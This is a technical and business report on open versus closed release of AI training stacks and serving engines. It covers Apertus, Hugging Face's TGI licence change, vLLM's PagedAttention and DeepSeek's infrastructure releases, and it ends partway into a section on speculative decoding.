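# Open and closed release of AI training and serving software: intellectual property, community contribution and on-premises use

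## The software behind a language model and what releasing it means

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training. The training stack is all the software developers use to produce the weights and then run the model. It includes the framework that runs the training, the small programs that drive the chips, the post-training pipeline that turns a raw model into an assistant, and the serving engine that answers users. A developer can publish the weights and keep the stack private, do the reverse, or publish some of each. Its choice about the stack affects how much of its method rivals can copy and how easily customers can run the model on their own machines.

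### From raw text to an assistant

Apertus is a convenient example because its developers have published nearly everything. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released the first version in September 2025, in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion weights. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes the work from the engineers' perspective.

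Training starts with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a large body of text (15 trillion tokens for Apertus). After each batch, the software adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. A 70-billion-weight model in training does not fit on one GPU, so a training framework has to divide the work. The Apertus team made a modified copy, or fork, of Megatron-LM, Nvidia's public framework. They split the large matrices across the four GPUs of each machine, spread the model's layers over several machines, and ran many copies of that arrangement on different text. The 70B run lasted about three months and used more than 6 million GPU hours, on up to 4,096 GPUs at once.

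The kernels below the framework are small programs that each carry out one operation directly on a chip. The Apertus researchers chose an unusual activation function, a formula that the model applies to numbers inside each layer. Their Python implementation of the function would not compile with some versions of the surrounding software, so CSCS engineers wrote a kernel for it in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs, and then tuned it to run about 20% faster.

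Cluster tools keep all those chips working on one job. A scheduler called Slurm assigned machines and restarted the run when it reached its time limit, the training scripts saved a copy of the model every 250 steps, and communication libraries moved numbers between GPUs. A surprising share of the trouble came from this layer of software. One slowdown came from libfabric, a shared network library, which sent certain control messages in a class of traffic where congestion delayed them. The engineers and their suppliers found the cause, and the public library has included the fix since version 2.2, so other centres with the same network can download it. Programmers call this practice of contributing a change to the shared version, instead of keeping it in a private copy, upstreaming.

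Post-training comes next, and *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes its steps for the newer version. The model first learns to imitate about 3.7 million example conversations (supervised finetuning), then does a further round on long documents. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the software strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The model then trains on pairs of answers to favour the better one, and the 8B model gets a last stage based on a published charter of principles.

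The order of the steps matters, which illustrates why people in the field distinguish a pipeline's code from its recipe (the settings, data mixtures and sequence of steps). On RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long inputs, the 8B model scored 61.5% at 128,000 tokens before post-training. Ordinary finetuning cut that to 18.9%, and the long-document round brought it back to 59.5%. A competitor with the same code but no recipe would have had to discover both the drop and the fix by experiment.

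Reinforcement learning also uses serving software during training. The model has to generate many answers for scoring, and Coles and colleagues point out that the system must therefore serve several instances of the model in parallel while it trains. A developer that publishes a fast serving engine is thus also giving rivals part of what they need for post-training.

### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

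The serving engine handles the questions users send. It keeps the weights loaded, queues requests from many people and runs the model for all of them. Several companies can use the same engine, as they do with the open-source vLLM.

In every layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. To work out what a token should draw from the text so far, the layer compares that token's query $q$ with the key $k_i$ of every token up to that point, and uses the results to weight the values $v_i$:

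$$\text{output} = \sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of each query and key. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the answer grows, so the engine stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them.

The engine produces each answer in two phases. During prefill, it runs the whole prompt through the model in one pass, fills the cache and produces the first token. During decode, it produces the remaining tokens one by one, adding an entry to the cache each time. *InferScale* (2026) identifies prefill as a major part of the user's wait for the first token, with computation that grows as the square of the prompt's length unless the engine can reuse a cached beginning.

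Prefill and decode strain different parts of the machine. Prefill does a lot of arithmetic on many tokens at once, and according to *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026), a single long prompt can saturate a GPU. A decode step does little arithmetic but must read the weights and the cache from memory again for every token. Engines therefore batch the decode steps of many users, so that each read of the weights serves all of them.

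What limits the batch is often the cache. Its size in bytes is

$$2 \times L \times H \times d \times b \times n$$

for $L$ layers, $H$ sets of keys and values per layer, $d$ numbers in each key or value, $b$ bytes per number and $n$ tokens. Take a hypothetical model with 80 layers, 8 sets, 128 numbers and 2 bytes. Each token then needs about 328 kilobytes, and an input of 262,144 tokens (the most that Apertus 1.5 accepts) needs about 86 gigabytes, for one user. So engineers put great effort into compressing the cache, moving it to cheaper storage and reusing it between the turns of a conversation.

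Some operators run prefill and decode on separate groups of machines. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of the field, cautions that the benefit depends on the mix of requests, the overhead of moving data between machines and the scale of the system. An engine tuned for thousands of GPUs may not suit a hospital with one server.

### What each layer gives away

| Layer | What publishing it reveals | Who has the hardware to use it | What an on-premises customer needs from it |
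|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster tools | How the developer schedules long jobs and recovers from faults | Operators of large clusters | Basic tools to start, watch and restart the server |
| Training framework | How the developer divides a model over many chips | For pretraining, large companies and national centres; for finetuning, many more | Nothing, unless it trains the model further |
| Kernels | Ways of getting more speed from a particular chip | Anyone with that chip | Versions that work on the chips it owns |
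| Post-training pipeline | How the developer shapes behaviour; with recipe and data, most of the method | Companies and university groups, depending on model size | Parts of it, if it adapts the model to its own data |
| Serving engine | How the developer batches requests and manages the cache, and so part of its cost advantage | Anyone with enough memory for the weights | All of it, plus updates, and installation without a network if the site is air-gapped |

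The software that on-premises customers need is mostly separate from the software that would reveal the developer's secrets. These customers can do without the pretraining framework and usually without the post-training pipeline, so a developer can serve them and still keep its training methods secret. Few outsiders have the hardware to use a framework built for thousands of GPUs, but those few include the developer's closest competitors.

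### Degrees of release

At the closed end, the developer publishes nothing and sells access over the internet. This is now the most common arrangement for prominent models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), using a list that the research group Epoch AI curates, counts 45 of 95 notable models from 2025 as available through a programming interface only. Training code is scarcer still: developers withheld it for 80 of the 95 and released it as open source for 4. (The list is a selection, not a census.)

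The next step up is a paper, which describes what worked, sometimes in enough detail to rebuild it, but readers must write and debug the code themselves. If a developer releases only the weights, anyone with the hardware can run and finetune the model, but outsiders learn little about how the developer made it.

A developer can also release separate components, such as a kernel or a communication library, which outsiders fit into their own systems. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published both kinds, according to the forum thread *DeepSeek-R1*. A working engine is more useful to a customer because it runs without modification. The most open releases include the whole pipeline and its data. For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues list 14 code repositories, the finetuning data, the preference pairs and a checkpoint of the model after each post-training stage. Users must still accept an acceptable-use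 policy before downloading the final weights.

These degrees do not form a strict order, because an engine can be public while the weights it runs are private. Official labels reflect this poorly. On 29 May 2026 the ministers of the G7 countries approved four labels for AI models, which are, from least to most open, "Weights Available", "Open Weights", "Open Source AI" and "Open Source AI with Open Data". All four require deployment code, but under the glossary, code that only makes the model compatible with standard engines is enough. A developer can therefore earn the "Open Weights" label while keeping its production engine secret.

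### What counts as open source AI

The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a separate definition for AI in 2024. Under it, users must be free to use, study, modify and share a system, and the developer must supply whatever a person would need to modify it properly. This consists of the parameters, detailed information about the training data, and "the complete source code used to train and run the system".

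The code requirement covers the programs that filtered and processed the data, the training code with the arguments and settings the developer used, the validation and testing code, and the code for running the model. This includes much of what this report calls the recipe, as well as the pipeline. The wording is less clear about whether "run" includes a company's production serving engine or only some program that runs the model correctly.

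Developers of ordinary open-source software don't have to publish the tools that built it, and may compile it with a proprietary compiler. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* says training code is different because, unlike a compiler, it is not standard enough to be replaced by another, so nobody else can take the system in a new direction without it.

Open weights fall short for the same reason. Someone with only the weights can finetune them, but cannot rerun the training, trace a fault to the stage that introduced it, or rebuild the model without some part of its data. When volunteers tested the definition on existing models, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not, because of missing components, restrictive terms or both.

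The fiercest critics wanted the definition to require more disclosure. Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, argued that training data is the real source code of a neural network, so a definition that lets developers withhold it makes no sense. The Initiative answered that some data, such as medical records, cannot legally be shared, and that a strict rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche. Both arguments have merit. A pipeline released without its data shows how the developer worked, which is most of what a competitor wants, but it does not let an auditor reproduce the result. The later G7 text is somewhat closer to the critics' position, because it excuses a developer from publishing data only where sharing is legally or technically impossible.

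### Copyright, patents, trade secrets and licences

Copyright protects the text of a program from the moment someone writes it, but not the underlying method, so a rival who reads a description of it and writes new code does not infringe copyright. Whether copyright covers a model's weights is unsettled.

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, usually until 20 years after filing, in return for describing it publicly. The patent applies even to people who develop the same invention independently. Countries differ on which software methods can be patented.

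Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, if its owner takes reasonable care to keep it secret. The owner has a legal remedy against theft and breach of confidence, but not against a rival who works out the same thing independently. Publication permanently ends the protection.

Under a permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, the copyright owner lets anyone use, change and sell the code, with few conditions beyond keeping the legal notices. Apache 2.0 also licenses the contributors' patents that the code relies on, but anyone who sues claiming that the code infringes a patent loses that patent licence. Neither licence requires a company to publish its improvements.

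As a middle course between publishing a program and keeping it in-house, a developer can deliver a compiled engine to a customer under a confidentiality agreement. The software is then on the customer's machines, but the source code stays secret and the customer depends on the developer for every fix.

### The arguments over publishing

One commercial reason to publish code is that outside users run it on hardware and workloads the developer never tried, and some send back fixes for free. Another is influence, since other companies build around designs they can see and change. The publisher Tim O'Reilly argues that markets stay open when users can swap one component for another, whatever the licence on any single part. He recalls the founder of the Linux company Red Hat saying that it really sold control. Buyers of AI seem to want something similar. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs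 Toward Openness* lists auditing, data privacy, security, control over deployment and cost among the reasons for adoption.

Governments also hear the argument that openness helps the wider economy. Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth* reports that across 33 countries, the OECD found a statistically significant positive relationship between economic growth and open-source AI activity, measured by contributions on the code-sharing site GitHub. This is weak evidence that openness causes growth, because countries with thriving software industries would probably have more of both. Even if openness does help a country's economy, the company that gave its code away may not benefit.

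One argument against open release is that a competitor can combine published methods with its own private ones and return nothing. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that this already happens on a large scale, with closed laboratories using volunteers' tools, datasets and finetuning techniques. Open release also raises security concerns, because attackers can read public code too. The G7 ministers include vulnerabilities, supply-chain risks and dual use (civilian technology with military or criminal applications) among the matters to weigh.

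Publishing also takes work. Internal code tends to depend on other internal code, and a contributor to the forum thread *DeepSeek-R1* observed that groups that develop in private and release only at the end struggle to make the result useful to others. After the release, someone must answer questions, review outside changes and keep the public and private versions consistent.

A developer loses more by publishing its software if the secret would have lasted longer. It loses little by releasing a kernel that competitors would have matched within a few months, but more by releasing a training recipe that took a year of failed runs to develop. What it gains is just as uncertain. Tan and colleagues counted about 6 million monthly downloads in May 2025 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which came with weights and a restrictive licence, and 29,000 for OLMo 2 7B, from a project that publishes its training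 code and data. Most people who download a model apparently do not choose it because its training code is open.

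## Hugging Face's restricted licence and the shared engine vLLM

Hugging Face runs the largest public library of AI models and earns part of its income by running those models for paying customers. In July 2023 it tried to protect that business by changing the licence for new versions of its serving engine, Text Generation Inference (TGI). Earlier versions were available under Apache 2.0, but the new licence barred other companies from selling the engine as a hosted service. Hugging Face dropped this restriction in April 2024 and later stopped developing the engine. Many hosting companies now run vLLM instead of TGI. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released vLLM under Apache 2.0 a few weeks before Hugging Face changed TGI's licence.

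### A licence aimed at hosting companies

Dehaene's *Text-Generation-Inference v1.0+ new license* announced that Hugging Face would release TGI under the Hugging Face Optimized Inference License (HFOIL) from version 1.0. Version 0.9.4 and earlier versions stayed under Apache 2.0. TGI had begun as an internal tool, but by mid-2023 it ran the company's paid hosting product, Inference Endpoints, and commercial partners such as Amazon, Microsoft and IBM used it in their own AI services. Under the new licence, anyone could still read the code, do research with it or run it inside their own company. A business that wanted to sell a hosted or managed service built on TGI needed a separate agreement.

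Dehaene acknowledged that HFOIL, a type of licence programmers call source-available, was not truly open source. It would make no difference to most users, only to cloud providers without a partnership. Dehaene also wrote that "TGI is not meant as a community-driven project", although outside contributions were still welcome.

Julien Chaumond, a co-founder of Hugging Face, later said the licence was motivated by a worry that companies with more resources could "just host an exact copy of our cloud services" (quoted in Willison, 2024). Apache 2.0 allowed this. A cloud company with cheaper GPUs could download each release and undercut Hugging Face on price, while Hugging Face still paid the engineers.

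Other companies had already used licences this way. Borisov (2023), in *Fork of Text Generation Inference*, listed MongoDB, Grafana and Elasticsearch as popular projects that changed their terms after they gained users. But a database is hard to replace, because it holds the customer's data and the customer's programs depend on its query language. A serving engine is easier to replace, because it doesn't need to keep any data after a conversation ends. vLLM's server also accepted requests in the format of OpenAI's interface, so an application written for that format could switch to it with little rewriting. A restrictive licence protects a company only if its competitors have no good substitute, and by July 2023 Hugging Face's competitors could use vLLM.

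Borisov's company, DeepInfra, sells hosted models, so the new terms affected it directly. On 9 August it published its own copy of TGI under Apache 2.0 and promised to maintain it and accept outside changes. Borisov objected most to terms changing after developers had built an application around a project. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, had copied version 0.9.4 a week before DeepInfra published its copy. Scale AI's copy had 23 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough measure of interest) and one fork when the project index Ecosyste.ms last checked it, on 12 September 2023.

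Hugging Face could take fixes from these copies, since Apache 2.0 allows that, but the copies' maintainers could not take its newer code without accepting HFOIL. Outsiders who improved the official version were now working on software that only Hugging Face and its partners could sell as a service.

On 8 April 2024 Chaumond, posting as julien-c (2024), announced that TGI was back under Apache 2.0, along with a companion engine for text embeddings (lists of numbers that search systems use to compare passages). In the statement that Willison quoted, Chaumond called the restricted licence an unsuccessful experiment. He said it had brought in no extra business by itself and had hampered or at least complicated outside contributions, because any departure from the standard licences creates legal uncertainty. Companies rarely volunteer that their own decisions failed, so the account is fairly credible.

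### PagedAttention

vLLM started from a problem with memory: the space for KV caches limits how many requests an engine can batch. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, worked through the numbers for OPT-13B, a public model with 13 billion weights. Each token needs about 800 kilobytes of cache, so a request of the maximum length, 2,048 tokens, needs about 1.6 gigabytes. On an Nvidia A100 GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory, the weights take 26 and leave about 12 for the cache.

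Earlier engines stored each request's cache in one unbroken stretch of memory. The length of an answer isn't known in advance, so these engines reserved room for the longest possible one. Each reservation took 1.6 gigabytes, so only seven requests fit on that GPU. A request that stopped after 300 tokens would have used about 0.24 gigabytes of its reservation, and other requests could not use the rest. More memory was lost in gaps between reservations of different sizes. When Kwon and colleagues measured their versions of these older designs, only 20.4% to 38.2% of the cache memory held data for actual tokens.

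Operating systems solved a similar problem decades ago with paging. They divide memory into small pages of equal size, give a program whichever pages are free, and keep a table of where each page is. PagedAttention applies this method to the KV cache. The engine divides the cache's memory into blocks that each hold the keys and values of a fixed number of tokens (16 by default) and keeps a block table for each request.

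Kwon and colleagues illustrate the procedure with blocks of four tokens and a prompt of seven. The engine needs two blocks for the prompt and happens to take numbers 7 and 1. It adds a third, number 3, only when those are full:

| Step | Tokens in the cache | Block 7 | Block 1 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After prefill | 7 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | free |
| After the first decode step | 8 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | free |
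| After the second decode step | 9 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

To find the keys and values of token $t$ (counting from zero), the attention kernel looks up the block and then the slot within it. With $B$ tokens per block and a block table $T$, the slot number is

$$T[\lfloor t/B \rfloor] \times B + (t \bmod B)$$

For the ninth token, $t = 8$, the table entry is 3 and the slot is 12. The result is the same wherever the keys and values sit in memory, so paging does not change the model's answers. A request wastes only the unfilled part of its last block. With 16-token blocks, that is at most 15 tokens, or about 12 megabytes for OPT-13B.

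The block table also lets requests share memory. If a user asks for two answers to one prompt, both block tables can point to the same prompt blocks, and the engine counts how many requests use each block. It copies a shared block only when it has to write to that block for one of the answers. A company that puts the same instructions in front of every user's question can store the cache for those instructions once. In a translation test with a shared prefix of 341 tokens, vLLM handled 3.58 times as many requests as a rival design that was given the length of each answer in advance.

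If the blocks run out anyway, vLLM interrupts the requests that arrived last. It either moves their cache to the computer's ordinary memory or deletes it and recomputes it later. Recomputing the cache is faster than building it the first time, because the engine can run the prompt and the partial answer through the model together in one prefill pass.

This bookkeeping slows the attention kernel, which took 20% to 26% longer than the one in FasterTransformer, a highly tuned engine from Nvidia. The larger batches more than made up for it, and overall the Berkeley group reported two to four times the throughput of earlier systems at the same latency. One of those systems, Orca, was not publicly available, so the group had to write its own version and guess how Orca managed memory. The advantage shrank when memory was plentiful, as with a 175-billion-weight model on eight large GPUs answering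 short requests. The figures compare engines as they stood in 2023, so they are not a sound basis for choosing one today.

The first version of vLLM had only about 8,500 lines of Python and 2,000 of C++ and CUDA. Its developers adapted the attention kernel from FasterTransformer, whose code Nvidia had published. Their own idea, PagedAttention, then also spread through published code, and Hugging Face's *Text Generation Inference* lists it among TGI's features.

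### How companies share vLLM

A university laboratory cannot maintain an engine for every new model and chip alone, and other organisations soon helped Berkeley maintain vLLM. In July 2024 the project's maintainers named Anyscale, AWS, CentML, Databricks, IBM, Neural Magic, Roblox and Snowflake among them (vLLM, 2024). They also reported that 8 of the 10 official partners for real-time use of Llama 3.1, Meta's new open-weight model, were running it on vLLM.

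Berkeley has since given vLLM to the Linux Foundation, according to PyTorch's *vLLM*. It is now a hosted project of the PyTorch Foundation, which also looks after PyTorch, the framework on which most AI software runs. PyTorch describes the project's governance model as neutral. Under vLLM's *Governance Process*, the right to approve changes belongs to individuals, not their employers, and no one can buy a seat. Employers still matter a good deal in practice, since they pay most of the people who have time for the work.

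In *Investing in Inferact*, Bornstein, Cui and Raghuram (2026) report that vLLM had more than 2,000 contributors and over 50 core developers by January 2026. They write for the venture capital firm a16z, which was investing in a vLLM company at the time. They also report that vLLM was running on more than 400,000 GPUs at any moment, counting only those they knew of.

Luu (2026), in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*, reports that the vLLM project accepted 1,918 changes in June 2026, about 64 a day. It supported more than 1,000 model architectures and 600 types of accelerator. A change that works on one chip may fail to compile on another or make a model slower without producing an error, so a substantial change can set off more than 100 test jobs. Partner organisations lend much of the hardware for these tests, which Luu values at millions of dollars a year. They install a small program that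 fetches test jobs, runs them and sends back the results, so they don't have to give the project access to their networks.

Luu thanks 60 people by name for work on the testing system. Fifteen were at Red Hat, which sells supported versions of open-source software. Meta, Nvidia and the start-up Inferact had seven each, Google six, AMD and Intel four each, Amazon three, Arm two and Hugging Face one. The list covers only testing, so it is weak evidence of who writes the rest of the engine, but it shows that direct competitors work on the same code. vLLM's *Committers* also lists a developer whose area is support for AMD's GPUs.

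vLLM supports so many models and chips that it is hard to keep them all working at once. In May 2026 the project released version 0.20.0 and had to issue two emergency patches within days. The release had broken OpenAI's gpt-oss models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips when users split a model across several GPUs, and had badly slowed DeepSeek V4 on another Nvidia system. The project's tests missed both faults because none ran those models from start to finish on that hardware. The maintainers now test 17 combinations of model and chip every night, still a tiny fraction of those the engine supports. A hospital or bank that runs vLLM on an unusual chip should probably run its own tests before each upgrade.

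*Building the Open Intelligence Layer* (Simpson, 2026) reported on 4 December that vLLM was still being released every two weeks. On a large Nvidia system, vLLM generated tokens with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at a rate within 6% of that of DeepSeek's own engine.

### Companies founded on free engines

The people who created vLLM now also have a company, Inferact. *Inferact Launched* (Mo, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) announced in January that the company had raised $150 million at a valuation of $800 million, in a round led by a16z and Lightspeed. The founders include several of vLLM's core maintainers and Ion Stoica, the director of the Berkeley laboratory where vLLM began.

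A second open engine, SGLang, has followed the same path. Ying Sheng, also an author of the PagedAttention paper, created it with others in 2023 at LMSYS, a nonprofit founded by university researchers. In May 2026 Sheng and Banghua Zhu launched RadixArk with $100 million at a valuation of $400 million. Accel led the round, and Nvidia's venture fund, AMD and MediaTek took part. Thomas Wolf, another co-founder of Hugging Face, invested personally. RadixArk lists Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and xAI among SGLang's users. It is building paid products on SGLang and on Miles, a reinforcement-learning framework it open-sourced in November 2025, as SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, AMD back $100M round for AI tooling startup RadixArk* (2026) reported.

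Investors have put $250 million into two companies whose main software anyone can download. They presumably expect to profit from services around the engines. SiliconANGLE's *Inferact launches with $150M in funding to commercialize vLLM* (2026) took the founders' announcement as a hint that Inferact would run a paid version for its customers. It also found a job advertisement that mentioned monitoring, troubleshooting and disaster recovery.

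### What contributors gain and free-riders take

Apache 2.0 lets a company build a business on vLLM without contributing to it. Bornstein and colleagues write that nearly all the leading hosted inference services use vLLM internally. Some of them probably contribute little, but they still get the engine, early support for new models and the results of other people's testing. Some companies also keep their improvements private. DeepSeek, for instance, ran its own fork of vLLM for a long time.

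The arrangement survives because many contributors gain something that free-riders can't take from them. When AMD's engineers speed up vLLM on AMD chips, AMD can sell more chips. Simpson reports that vLLM on AMD's MI355X matched the throughput per GPU of Nvidia's B300 system on one test with the Kimi K3 model, which is valuable advertising for AMD. Laboratories that release open weights contribute code so that customers can run the model on the day it is released. A company with a private fork has to reconcile it with some 1,900 changes a month or fall behind, so it has a strong reason to upstream any code it doesn't need to keep secret.

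These incentives work less well for dull jobs such as making releases, tracking down flaky tests and reviewing strangers' code. This work helps everyone about equally, so each company would rather another one did it. Mistakes in the shared code, including security flaws, also reach everyone who runs it. Red Hat does a lot of this maintenance because it sells reliability. Bornstein and colleagues say that supporting the open project is Inferact's main goal for the foreseeable future.

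But Inferact's investors will eventually want a return, which puts the company close to where Hugging Face stood in 2023. Mo and colleagues promise that "the optimizations we develop flow back to the community". Bornstein and colleagues also expect Inferact to build a commercial engine, and to work with existing hosting providers instead of competing with them. If Inferact does sell hosted vLLM, it will compete with those providers, and its best improvements will be worth more to it if it keeps them private for a while, which Apache 2.0 allows. Inferact can't easily repeat Hugging Face's move and put the official vLLM under a restrictive licence, because the project now belongs to a foundation.

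### Whether the licence cost Hugging Face its lead

Hugging Face may have lost to vLLM because restricting the licence of its own engine, TGI, drove contributors away. Chaumond's admission about contributions supports this, as do the kinds of companies that objected or left. The licence restricted businesses that sell hosted models, which have more reason than anyone to make a serving engine faster and the engineers to do it. Several of vLLM's maintainers in July 2024, such as Anyscale, Databricks and Snowflake, sold cloud services. They would have needed Hugging Face's permission to sell a service built on TGI during the months when vLLM was gathering support.

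vLLM's performance gave hosting companies a good reason to choose it in the summer of 2023, regardless of the licences. In *vLLM*, Kwon, Li and colleagues launched the engine that June, while TGI was still under Apache 2.0, and called TGI the previous state of the art. They measured 2.2 to 2.5 times TGI's throughput when each request called for one answer, and 3.3 to 3.5 times when it called for three. They ran this benchmark themselves, on two fairly small Llama models, so the exact ratios deserve some suspicion. LMSYS, which ran a public chatbot site on donated university GPUs, had also switched from an older Hugging Face library to vLLM and halved the number of GPUs it needed for that traffic.

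Speed alone doesn't explain the next two years, though. PagedAttention was public, and TGI adopted it. In *TGI is back to Apache 2.0!*, the release notes for version 2.0, Hugging Face claimed to have the fastest open-source engine for Cohere's Command R+ model. That is a vendor's claim about a single model, but it suggests that TGI was at least competitive by April 2024. The same notes announced support for a multimodal model (one that handles images as well as text), only the second that TGI could run.

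Model coverage seems to have become more important over time, and it depends on how many people are willing to write code for an engine. The two explanations overlap here, because if the licence discouraged contributors in 2023, Hugging Face's engine would later have lacked support for some models and chips.

Going back to Apache 2.0 did not revive TGI. *Migrate from Hugging Face TGI to vLLM or SGLang on GPU Cloud* (2026), by the GPU rental company Spheron, reports that Hugging Face put TGI into maintenance mode in December 2025 and made the repository read-only on 21 March 2026. Hugging Face's documentation confirms the maintenance mode but still offers to accept small fixes, which a read-only repository would not allow. Star History's *huggingface/text-generation-inference* showed 10,800 stars in April 2026, while Luu gives 86,000 for vLLM in July. If the restricted licence had been the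 main obstacle, twenty months without it should have helped. However, the change may have come too late, because contributors go where other contributors already are.

The licence probably made TGI's bad position worse. TGI was already behind on speed when Hugging Face imposed it, and the company lost outside help just when it needed to catch up. But Dehaene's point about community may matter more than the legal terms. Hugging Face had built TGI as a production tool for its own products, and changing the licence did not by itself give AMD or Google a say in its development. vLLM's developers invited those companies in and let them add support for their own chips. One company's product team probably could not have kept up with that under any licence.

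Hugging Face seems to have kept the business it was trying to protect, despite losing the engine. *Machine Learning At Your Service*, the sales page for Inference Endpoints, offers customers vLLM and SGLang alongside TGI. The company recommends and contributes to both vLLM and SGLang, and says both have adopted an approach TGI started, relying on the model definitions in Transformers, Hugging Face's open-source library. Competitors can download all three engines and sell the same service, as Hugging Face feared in 2023, but customers still pay Hugging Face for hosting.

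## DeepSeek: from single kernels to the DeepInfer serving engine

DeepSeek, the Chinese company that ran a private fork of vLLM for a long time, has published its own infrastructure software in stages. It released a set of kernels and libraries in February 2025 but decided two months later against releasing the engine that used them. It reversed that decision on 20 October 2026, when it published a serving engine, DeepInfer, under Apache 2.0. DeepInfer still lacks some of the software behind DeepSeek's own service.

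### The libraries of February 2025

DeepSeek (2025) announced that from 24 February it would open-source parts of its online service, with one release a day for five days. It had built this software for V3 and R1, two mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. This reduces computation, but the experts take up so much memory that operators usually spread them over many GPUs (expert parallelism). The system then has to send each token to the GPUs that hold its experts and return the results.

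| Release | What it does | DeepSeek's figures |
|---|---|---|
| FlashMLA | Runs attention during decode on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, using the compressed keys and values that DeepSeek's models store | Reads 3,000 gigabytes a second from memory on an H800 GPU |
| DeepEP | Carries tokens to their experts and back, with one set of kernels for training and prefill and another for decode | None in the announcement |
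| DeepGEMM | Multiplies matrices of 8-bit numbers | Over 1,350 trillion operations a second, with about 300 lines of core code |
| DualPipe | Arranges training so that GPUs compute while data moves between them | None in the announcement |
| EPLB | Evens out the work when some experts are busier than others | None in the announcement |
| 3FS | Pools the solid-state drives of many machines into one file system, for training data and stored KV caches | 6.6 tebibytes a second across 180 machines |

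DeepSeek's FlashMLA kernel reads its cache in blocks of 64 tokens, using the paging idea that the Berkeley group had published with vLLM. Anyone with a Hopper GPU could try FlashMLA or DeepGEMM, but DeepEP and 3FS are useful mainly to operators of large clusters.

On the sixth day DeepSeek described its serving system as a whole. One machine with eight H800s handled 73,700 input tokens a second in prefill or produced 14,800 output tokens a second in decode. DeepSeek put its "cost profit margin" at 545%, meaning $5.45 of profit for every dollar spent on serving, or about 84% of revenue. The margin was theoretical, since DeepSeek also served many users for free. The throughput figures were useful to competitors even without the code, because a hosting company that got a third of that speed from the same chips now had good reason to think its software was at fault.

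### Why the engine stayed private in 2025

Outside contributors supplied bug fixes for the libraries, and DeepSeek considered releasing the whole engine. In April 2025 it gave three reasons for not doing so. The engine had started as a copy of vLLM that was by then more than a year old, and DeepSeek's engineers had customised it so heavily for their own models that others would find it hard to extend. The engine also depended on internal tools, including those that managed DeepSeek's cluster. Finally, the company called itself "a small research team" without the capacity to maintain a large open-source project.

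Preparing an engine like that for release takes a lot of work. Programmers have to replace every call to an internal tool with something outsiders can install, test the result on machines set up differently from their own, and write down what colleagues used to explain in person. The work probably grows with each year that a private fork diverges from the public version.

Libraries avoid most of these problems. A kernel takes and returns arrays of numbers, so it doesn't matter which program manages the cluster. DeepSeek therefore promised to pull more reusable pieces out of its engine and contribute design improvements to existing open-source projects. It also promised to work with those projects before each model launch, so that their engines would run new models well from the first day.

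### What vLLM gained

vLLM can now use FlashMLA, DeepEP and DeepGEMM, but it is hard to tell how much faster they made it. Benchmarks usually measure a whole engine, and many other parts of vLLM changed over the same period. In a summary of vLLM's version 0.11.0, robertnishihara, in *vLLM Completes Migration to V1 Engine with DeepSeek Serving at 2.2k Tokens/Second*, reports 2,200 tokens a second on Nvidia's H200, apparently per GPU. DeepSeek's own February 2025 figure works out at 1,850 output tokens a second per GPU. The H200 has more memory than the H800, and faster memory, so these numbers don't show that vLLM had overtaken DeepSeek's private engine. They do suggest that outsiders could get roughly the same speed from public software.

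The vLLM project reports that the cloud company DigitalOcean served DeepSeek V3.2 on vLLM at up to 230 tokens a second per user, more than four times what most hosting companies reported for that model. Some of those companies presumably also used vLLM, so much of the difference must have come from tuning and hardware.

SGLang's results with DeepSeek V4 Pro show how much outside engineers can raise throughput after a model's launch. According to PyTorch, SGLang ran the model at about 2,200 tokens a second per GPU on Nvidia's GB300 on the day of its release in April 2026, and at about 11,200 by June, with a similar speed for each user. One of the changes was a version of MegaMoE, a kernel that combines many steps of an expert layer. DeepSeek publishes a kernel of that name in DeepGEMM. The other changes included better cache compression and bug fixes, so DeepSeek's code can account for only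 part of the fivefold gain.

Other companies also fixed software for DeepSeek's designs. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI hardware, found that Nvidia's open engine ran V4 poorly at first. SemiAnalysis staff repaired the code that launched one of the kernels, and Nvidia merged the fix.

### Speculative decoding with DSpark

Decode is limited more by memory than by arithmetic, so checking several tokens in one step often takes little more time than producing one. Speculative decoding uses this by having a small draft model predict the next few tokens and the main model check them all in a single pass.

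Suppose that the draft model gave a token probability $p_d$ and the main model gives it $p_t$. The engine accepts the token with probability $\min(1, p_t/p_d)$. At the first rejection it discards the rest of the draft and takes a replacement token from the main model. If it accepts every guess, the main model adds one more token. With this rule, the output follows exactly the same probabilities as it would without the draft model. The average time per token is

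$$\frac{T_{\text{draft}} + T_{\text{verify}}}{\tau}$$

where the two times are those of drafting and checking, and $\tau$ is the average number of tokens gained per round.

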